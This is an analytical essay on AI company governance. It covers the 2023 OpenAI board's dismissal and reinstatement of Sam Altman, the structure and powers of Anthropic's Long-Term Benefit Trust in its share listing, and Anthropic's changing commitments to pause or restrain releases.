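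It is less clear whether the model skipped the review. Sutskever included the episode in a memo to the outside directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning in October 2025, he admits he got the story from Murati and never spoke to Jason Kwon, the company lawyer involved. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Schizer testified that a board could not tolerate a release without a safety review even if the model later proved safe, but he was assuming Musk's lawyers would prove the facts.

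The directors had other complaints. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether she wanted Toner off the board, after Toner published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman did follow the expected rules when OpenAI considered buying power from Helion, a fusion company in which he and Brockman had stakes. Both men disclosed their interests and did not vote. Zilis still had misgivings about the deal, which she called a "major bet on a speculative technology", according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

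Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. He said there had been "misunderstandings", and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board". He did not argue that a chief executive may keep directors uninformed. By the standard of acceptance that Perry and Tucker take from Hart, Altman and his accusers therefore accepted the same norm and disagreed over whether he had broken it.

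### A vote without warning

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. In the autumn of 2023 the three outside directors asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever thought dismissal was the appropriate response.

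Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". The memo named several people who could confirm or correct its claims, but Sutskever did not speak to them and did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to do so. He now says he has learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

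The directors faced a problem similar to Sir John Kerr's in Australia in 1975, because a warning would have given Altman time to act against them. He had already discussed Toner's removal with Sutskever, who had supported it at least at one point. If Altman and Brockman had won over both Sutskever and D'Angelo, they would have had four votes. That route was slower and less certain than Whitlam's, but the risk was real. Secrecy protected the directors until the vote, but it also meant that they had no considered answer from Altman and that almost nobody at the company was prepared for the news.

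### Five days in November

On Friday Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call, where the directors told him he was dismissed. They announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair but asked him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed.

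By Saturday staff and investors were demanding an explanation. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that there had been a breakdown in communication and that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing "an evil coup". Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board for its reasons, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to tell staff that much of their evidence had come from Murati, who was helping to lead the revolt even though they were relying on her to calm the company. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judges that Murati's own documents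 mostly make her account more confusing.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had started the talks. When executives warned at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A charity set up to make AI benefit humanity might have to close a dangerous company. But she said this to people whose jobs and savings were at stake, and the directors had not shown them any danger.

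On Sunday, talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon said publicly that the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Late on Sunday night, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

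On Monday staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. About 700 of the 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he testified in 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

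Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not, for the time being, as a director. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. The departing directors also obtained an outside investigation as a condition of the settlement.

### Why the staff could win

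OpenAI was a private company, so employees could sell their stakes in its future profits only through occasional tender offers, in which investors buy them at an agreed price. In November 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation earlier that year. Many employees were weeks away from a large payment that depended on the company staying intact, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

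Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. Microsoft ran the computers that trained OpenAI's models and had broad rights to its technology, so staff who moved there could have continued much of the same work, leaving the directors in control of a company without employees. Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to ABC7 News, he said Microsoft asked the board for clarity while making contingency plans to hire Altman and others. Even if that is accurate, those plans gave employees most of the leverage they needed.

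Money doesn't explain everyone's choice. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his stake. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Researchers who trusted neither Altman nor the board could reasonably want to keep the company working rather than see its staff leave, particularly when the board would not tell them what Altman had done.

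### What the review and the trial settled

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation for a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It did not find that they had acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

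OpenAI did not publish a full report of WilmerHale's review. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, an interview about a *New Yorker* investigation he had co-written, Farrow contrasts this with the firm's inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. He adds that people at OpenAI felt the company had covered things up or deliberately left them undocumented. Without the evidence, outsiders can't check how WilmerHale treated the disputed safety approvals. When Toner gave her account in 2024, OpenAI relied on the summary of the review. Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter, and that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Their support explains why the dismissal failed, but most of them had not seen the board's evidence.

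The trial of Musk's lawsuit supplied some details that the summary left out. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The verdict did not decide whether the dismissal was justified, since that was not Musk's claim. The testimony established that the directors' complaint about candour predated the dismissal. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described Altman as dishonest with colleagues or directors, and Sutskever had put the charge in writing before the vote. Toner told the court that no single event had caused the dismissal, and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight.

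Nobody has publicly established which of Altman's statements were lies and which were mistakes, and much of the evidence against him passed through Murati. Lightcap, Shear and OpenAI's summary all played down the role of safety, while Altman's critics put it near the centre. These two accounts can be reconciled. The directors believed that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and so could not have known whether a model was too dangerous to release. They do not seem to have believed that any particular model was too dangerous.

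### Guardians who do too little or too much

Critics usually say that mission guardians will be too weak, because they gain nothing personally by defending the mission while founders, investors and employees with equity press them every day to put profit first. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), accept this criticism but add that guardians may also do too much. Because guardians do not answer to investors or share their losses, they may take steps that ruin the company and damage the mission as well.

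The first example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had tried to end those sales because they considered them inconsistent with the brand's mission, and their attempt led Unilever to make the sales permanent. Unilever spun off its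 ice-cream business in 2025.

Gioino (2026), in a *Harvard Law* article based on an interview with Fried, writes that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. Ben & Jerry's can't account for all of that, because Unilever's shares also dropped sharply in January 2022 after it disclosed a failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The harm to the directors' own cause is better evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument, because it does not depend on explaining a share price.

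Fried and Reiter see the same double failure at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned with fewer opponents, and Sutskever and Murati later left to found rival companies. Fried told Gioino that he was not calling the directors bad people, but that they had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring does little to reduce the risk. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians.

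It is harder to show that the directors made OpenAI less safe than that they endangered its investors, because the effect on safety depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Murati had supported Altman's return, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Safety staff complained in 2024 about a shift towards products, but some of that shift had begun before the dismissal. If the directors would have lost influence over the company anyway, the events of 2023 show the limits of guardians' power at least as much as the danger of using it. The sample is also tiny, since Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have ever given guardians such powers, and Anthropic's guardians have never faced a comparable test.

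A power to remove the directors would not have changed much in 2023 either. OpenAI's investors had no vote, yet they, the staff and Microsoft got the board's decision reversed in five days. A formal vote might have made the reversal more orderly, but it would not have given the directors more support.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that the decision was within their discretion. But they could not make employees work for his successor or make Microsoft stay neutral. They needed to persuade people, and their conduct made that much harder. They had not checked Sutskever's evidence with the witnesses he named or made sure that Murati would support them in public. They accused Altman of dishonesty in general terms and refused to give an example, so employees who knew him had to decide whether to believe an accusation they could not check. Even a dated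 account of the three GPT-4 approvals would have given them some evidence to consider.

The board might have failed even if it had explained the dismissal better. The pending share sale gave staff a strong reason to want stability whatever Altman had done, and Microsoft would still have wanted to protect its investment. The directors' mistakes may have made a difficult dismissal impossible, but the board probably could not have made it last without first gaining the support of some senior executives or of Microsoft.

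The directors' decision was more defensible than their defeat suggests. They had good reason to expect Altman to use any warning against them, and the colleagues who had complained about him had done so in confidence. An inquiry before the vote would have been fairer, but it would probably have become known within days. The directors believed that a board could not do its job if it could not trust its information, and that this would matter more as the models became more capable. McCauley testified that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". If directors needed proof that satisfied the staff before they could act on a loss of trust, a chief executive who controlled the information could prevent them from acting at all. Before leaving, the directors secured an investigation and initially kept Altman and Brockman off the new board.

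In *The Economist* in 2024, in a passage quoted by Time, Toner and McCauley praised private efforts to develop AI responsibly but argued that without external oversight, such self-regulation would be unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives". They called on governments to take an active role.

### The aftermath for safety staff

Sutskever had also led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the safety researcher Jan Leike. The team worked on how to keep AI systems under human control when they are much more capable than people. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for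 more chips.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI had committed a share of the computing power it had in mid-2023, but it did not publish the total or set a yearly schedule. It could have replied that most of the four years remained. It could no longer say this after May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company dissolved their team, moving the remaining members to other groups. The commitment was voluntary, and its intended beneficiaries could not enforce it. Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had lost his board seat six months earlier.

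Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had much more to do. Later that year the company also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied how OpenAI and the world should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Campbell, a member of the team, could not find another post at OpenAI where she could continue the work, so she left. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, and that the directors who joined after the dismissal lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Although Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, she also said that his company, xAI, probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

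People who left had a financial reason to keep such criticism to themselves. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, or the chance to sell it in future tender offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

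Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, but it made his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual, and removed them from its standard exit papers.

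The agreements predated the dismissal, but they discouraged the kind of criticism that unwritten norms depend on. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff report safety concerns anonymously to their boards.

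## Anthropic's trust: the right to advise and the power to choose directors

Two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic published a different design for protecting a company's mission. At OpenAI, the people responsible for protecting the mission sat on the board and could replace the chief executive themselves. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust advise the company and choose most of its directors, but they do not run it.

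Anthropic's founders did not think the public benefit corporation was enough because, as Anthropic explained, the form makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders. A director who neglected the mission could keep the seat as long as stockholders were content. Anthropic therefore gave the power to elect and remove directors to people with no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this was the company's main addition to a standard legal form, and the power comes from a special class of shares.

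For three years outsiders knew the trust mostly from summaries like these, because Anthropic kept its agreement private. Anthropic published the agreement on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company priced them at $83 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest such offering on record.

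### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, most of which exist to separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
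| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic's arrangement to that of the New York Times, where the Sulzberger family's trust holds most of the shares that elect a majority of directors. Unlike the Sulzbergers, who own part of the newspaper, Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company prospers.

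The founders' share always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so the chief executive doesn't control it alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can direct it.

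The final prospectus qualifies this a little. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the Class A holders' vote, provided enough of them took part. Public investors could therefore decide a question that split the founders, but they cannot outvote founders who agree.

### Who fills the seven seats

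The board has seven seats. Stockholders elect three of the directors. Since the listing, four founders acting together have been able to decide all three elections. The trust elects and removes the other four directors, and the founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in those votes.

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred stockholders, mainly investors, elected one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists these directors in early October as Dario and Daniela Amodei for the common stockholders and Yasmin Razavi for the preferred. It lists the trust's directors as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, with the trust's fourth seat vacant. This conflicts with the Financial Times, which had counted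 four trust-chosen directors in September.

Anthropic's charter adds approval requirements for one of the four directors the trust can choose, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Three directors give the trust a large minority on the board, and the fourth gives it a majority. Whoever can refuse approval for that director therefore has a say in whether the trust controls the board.

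The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both as directors, but neither made his career in AI safety. According to the same report, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption, which was written for companies with a dominant owner, to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Anthropic created the trust to supervise executives, but the trust's power over the board has allowed an executive to take a larger part in governance.

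### A dispute over a launch

In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at Anthropic can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. Such a conflict could arise if one of the trust's seats fell vacant shortly before a launch, and the trustees wanted to appoint someone who would insist on three more weeks of testing while the founders wanted to release the model on time.

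The founders cannot vote down the appointment, since neither their special share nor their ordinary ones count in the election of the trust's directors. Public investors can't stop it either. If the vacancy is in the seat that needs additional approval, the approver can refuse, but the trustees could then remove one of their other three directors and give that seat to their candidate. A determined trust can therefore place one cautious director on the board without the approver's consent, though it needs that consent to place a fourth cautious director.

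One director cannot delay a launch alone. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The new director needs a majority of the board to overrule them. If the trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three and delay the launch or even replace the chief executive.

If the fourth seat is empty, the vote could be three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. If that rule still applied, a tie caused by the empty trust seat would let the chief executive decide a dispute over their own launch.

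The trustees have no vote at this meeting. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the prospectus that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and can act only through the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Apart from certain risk reports that need its explicit approval, the trust can do this only indirectly. If the directors it chose vote to launch, the trustees can replace them, but they have to find new directors first, and the model may be released by then. The new directors would also owe their duties to the company and would not have to follow the trustees' wishes.

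The delay therefore depends on the trustees hearing about the launch early and having chosen directors who will listen to them. If both conditions are met, the founders lose the vote and can reverse the result only by persuading some of the four directors, making the company unworkable, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, or changing the trust itself.

### How the trust can be overruled or ended

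Anthropic allowed stockholders to override the trust from the start. In 2023 it disclosed that a large enough majority of them could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Press accounts later gave the threshold as 85 per cent. At that level, any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes could have blocked a change.

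The override was not in the company's charter. When loops examined the version in force in early October 2026, the only relevant provision was a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's own consent. loops inferred that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Outsiders therefore could not verify the 85 per cent figure until the filing.

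The figure applies to the company before its listing. It remains unconfirmed for the listed company, where different people hold the decisive votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first filing by a writer who follows AI companies, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the creation of the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on a few matters and nothing else. The conclusion is one reader's interpretation, and Anthropic later amended the filing, but it differs from the usual view of the override as a way for investors to overrule the trust.

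In the launch dispute, the founders would then have to persuade employees to vote to weaken the trust. Many employees hold shares that a delay might make less valuable, but many also joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety and might see the vote as a betrayal of that concern. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and prevailed by threatening to resign. Anthropic's staff appear to have a formal role in a similar decision, which could make such a conflict more orderly and could protect the trust if the founders' proposal fails.

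The founders' power can end before the trust's does. According to Libnanews, if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment after a further 450 days. The dissolution of Founder LLC can also end the founders' special vote. Class A holders would then elect the other three directors and decide other general matters, while the trust kept its four seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

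Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile bidder cannot replace them all at once. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to stockholders, but it also protects against the takeover threat that leads to amoral drift. If someone without the trust's mission obtained the trust's Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

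### Who can enforce the trust

A trust agreement is a legal document, so a court could hear a claim that someone had broken it, but only a few parties can bring one. Sharma lists the voting trustees, the company, the holder of the founders' share, and some outside shareholders. To qualify, an outside investor or group must have held at least 10 per cent of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year, and must keep that much until the litigation ends. The calculation leaves out shares that the trustees own and the founders' Class F share.

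At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a tenth of them would have cost about $110 billion. The threshold is lower because non-voting shares are excluded from the total, but few investors could ever meet it. Investors who first bought in the public offering cannot meet it before November 2027. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but non-voting shares don't help an owner qualify, and according to Anthropic's filing, strategic business partners are the main holders of those shares.

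By contrast, a $2 million stake can be enough to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Sharma stresses that the 10 per cent test restricts only enforcement of the trust, not other shareholder remedies. In a conflict with management, however, the company and the founders would oppose the trustees, so the trustees would probably have to enforce the trust themselves, and hardly anyone else could do so if they chose not to.

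### What the trustees have done

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five independent trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. Other appointments have included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, and Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Paul Christiano, one of the original five and a leading researcher on AI alignment, left in 2024 to work for the American government. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at recognising when executives are withholding something, but they will depend on others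 to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

The trust took almost three years to appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023 and allowed itself up to four years to phase in the trust's powers. The first director the trust chose, software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024, and Hastings followed a year later. In April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were a majority. Kreps stepped down on 22 May. If the October account of the vacancy is right, the trust had its majority for about five weeks, then lacked one for more than four months while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

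The trustees have used their access to management more than their votes on directors. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that they receive advance notice of model launches and meet management frequently, and that they had encouraged a limited rollout of Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This role resembles Bagehot's description of a monarch with the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, except that the trustees can also choose new directors if their advice is ignored.

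The advance notice matters most. Trustees who learned of a launch from Twitter, as Toner said OpenAI's directors did, could do nothing about it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's executives must always give the trustees this notice. The practice may already be a binding convention inside the company, but outsiders have few cases to judge by, and none in which telling the trustees was plainly inconvenient.

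The Mythos episode is weak evidence that the trustees can influence a reluctant management, since the executives seem to have wanted the same thing as the trustees. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among the choices that showed Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations left the company little choice in several of them. The trustees may have strengthened a decision that was already likely. They are not publicly known to have ever opposed management, whether by voting, by removing a director or by objecting in public.

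The kind of influence Bagehot described works in private, so a lack of public conflict could mean either that executives change their plans when the trustees object or that the trustees seldom object. Publishing even a short annual account of the trustees' advice and how management responded would help outsiders tell the difference.

### Too weak, or weak enough to work?

Critics argued for years that the trust might be powerless because stockholders could apparently overrule it, its terms were secret, and Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Gioino reported the Harvard view of the coming share sale under a headline about Wall Street being able to veto a safety mission.

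Fried and Reiter, who used the Ben & Jerry's dispute to argue that guardians can do too much, think that an investor override makes such a structure workable. Guardians who know that stockholders can remove them have a reason to avoid ruinous decisions. They can still make decisions that merely cost money, because removal takes a very large majority and some stockholders will probably support them or not vote. On this view, the limit on the trust's power also lets investors put money into the company without fearing that a few unpaid idealists will destroy it.

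The filing weakens both arguments. Wall Street does not seem to have a veto now, since public investors cannot outvote founders who agree with each other. Anthropic presents this as protection for the mission and describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of it. But if Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, the override that Fried and Reiter treat as a safeguard has passed from outside investors to insiders. Reckless guardians could cost the founders a great deal, because each founder holds more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. But the founders also include the two most senior executives, whose decisions the trust exists to check. They could therefore use the override to escape supervision, as well as to protect shareholders from losses caused by the guardians' mistakes.

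The trust still has some power, because overruling it would take the founders' agreement and, on Mowshowitz's reading, the employees' support. Anthropic would also have to explain the decision to customers and officials who had heard it cite the trust as proof of good faith. The critics were right about secrecy, and partly right about the record, because nobody has seen the trustees resist a decision that the founders cared about. Their claim that the trust could do nothing is harder to sustain now that it can elect a majority of a public company's board. The trust is weakest before it uses that power, when the trustees must decide whether a disagreement is serious enough to replace directors they chose themselves.

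Experts who spoke to the Associated Press doubted that the rest of the structure would settle such a disagreement. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports their view that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him. He said public benefit charters are meant to avoid this situation. Sarah Kreps, of Cornell, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

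Sharma suggests that boards work out in advance what 90 days without a launch would cost. Anthropic could afford a delay. On 30 September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion it has to pay for purchases and leases over the following twelve months. But its total commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and related infrastructure, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which one delay would not threaten but a reputation for delays might.

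On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic has also warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so they would find it hard to complain that a delay was unexpected. If Amodei broke his promise, the trustees could object to him in private and then begin replacing directors. Public investors could sell their shares, but by then they might be more worried about a delay than about a broken promise.

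## Anthropic's promise to pause, and promises that depend on competitors

Amodei's listing-day promise to take as long as necessary had two predecessors. In Anthropic's early years, several people came away from conversations with Amodei or his colleagues believing that the company would not release models more capable than any already available. In September 2023 Anthropic promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

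### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company's March 2023 essay, explains that Anthropic did not want to speed up AI capabilities progress and chose to use the model for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers only when the best public systems had nearly caught up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed an Anthropic model labelled "Unreleased 2022" in November 2026. This is probably the same model, though the label alone does not prove it.

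Anthropic gave up an advantage by holding Claude back, since OpenAI became the first to reach a mass audience. The delay also didn't prevent a race. If Mallaby's account of the false rumour is right, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT to beat a launch that Anthropic had deliberately put off.

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models. The company claimed that they set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests. This surprised many people who followed Anthropic, because they thought it had committed not to release models that outperformed its competitors'.

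Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, believed the company had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then disclosed that he had discussed this with Amodei in late October 2022. He came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to advance before catching up. Others remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities where that helped safety research.

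These versions would have led to different decisions about Claude 3. Gwern's version ruled out releasing the best model on the market. Moskovitz's allowed the argument that a small lead over GPT-4, by then a year old, was not a meaningful advance. The loosest version did not rule out any specific action. Because the promise was not written down, nobody could show which version Amodei had intended, whether the promise applied after 2022, or who could change it.

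The public record did not settle the question either. The 2023 essay supported those who expected restraint. But in April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic, in a pitch to investors, had predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. Some critics concluded that Amodei had told investors one thing and safety advocates another. Their opponents replied that both accounts could be true, because a company could build a model far ahead of its competitors' and still sell only its second-best.

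Anthropic's defenders mostly denied that it had made the promise rather than claiming it had kept it, which suggests they did not regard the company as bound. *Anthropic AI made the right call* instead defends the release on the grounds that several companies with comparable products would split investors' money, while a clear leader could charge high prices and attract more of it. Even if this is correct, it does not answer people who had supported or joined Anthropic because they expected it to hold back. They had no contract to enforce, and criticism, the usual penalty for breaking a norm, had little force while the critics disagreed about what the norm was.

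### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's written policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, restricted models based on how dangerous they were and what safeguards they had, and did not mention whether they were the best on the market. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous capabilities required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

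*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes the company's 2023 explanation that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not build the necessary protection in time. Anthropic expected this to give its engineers a strong reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would let the company continue. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic dropped the word "implicitly" and described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

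Anthropic behaved as though the policy bound it. In October 2024 it reported its own lapses, including a round of tests it had finished three days late and others that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It would have had little reason to disclose such a short delay if it had regarded the policy as mere publicity.

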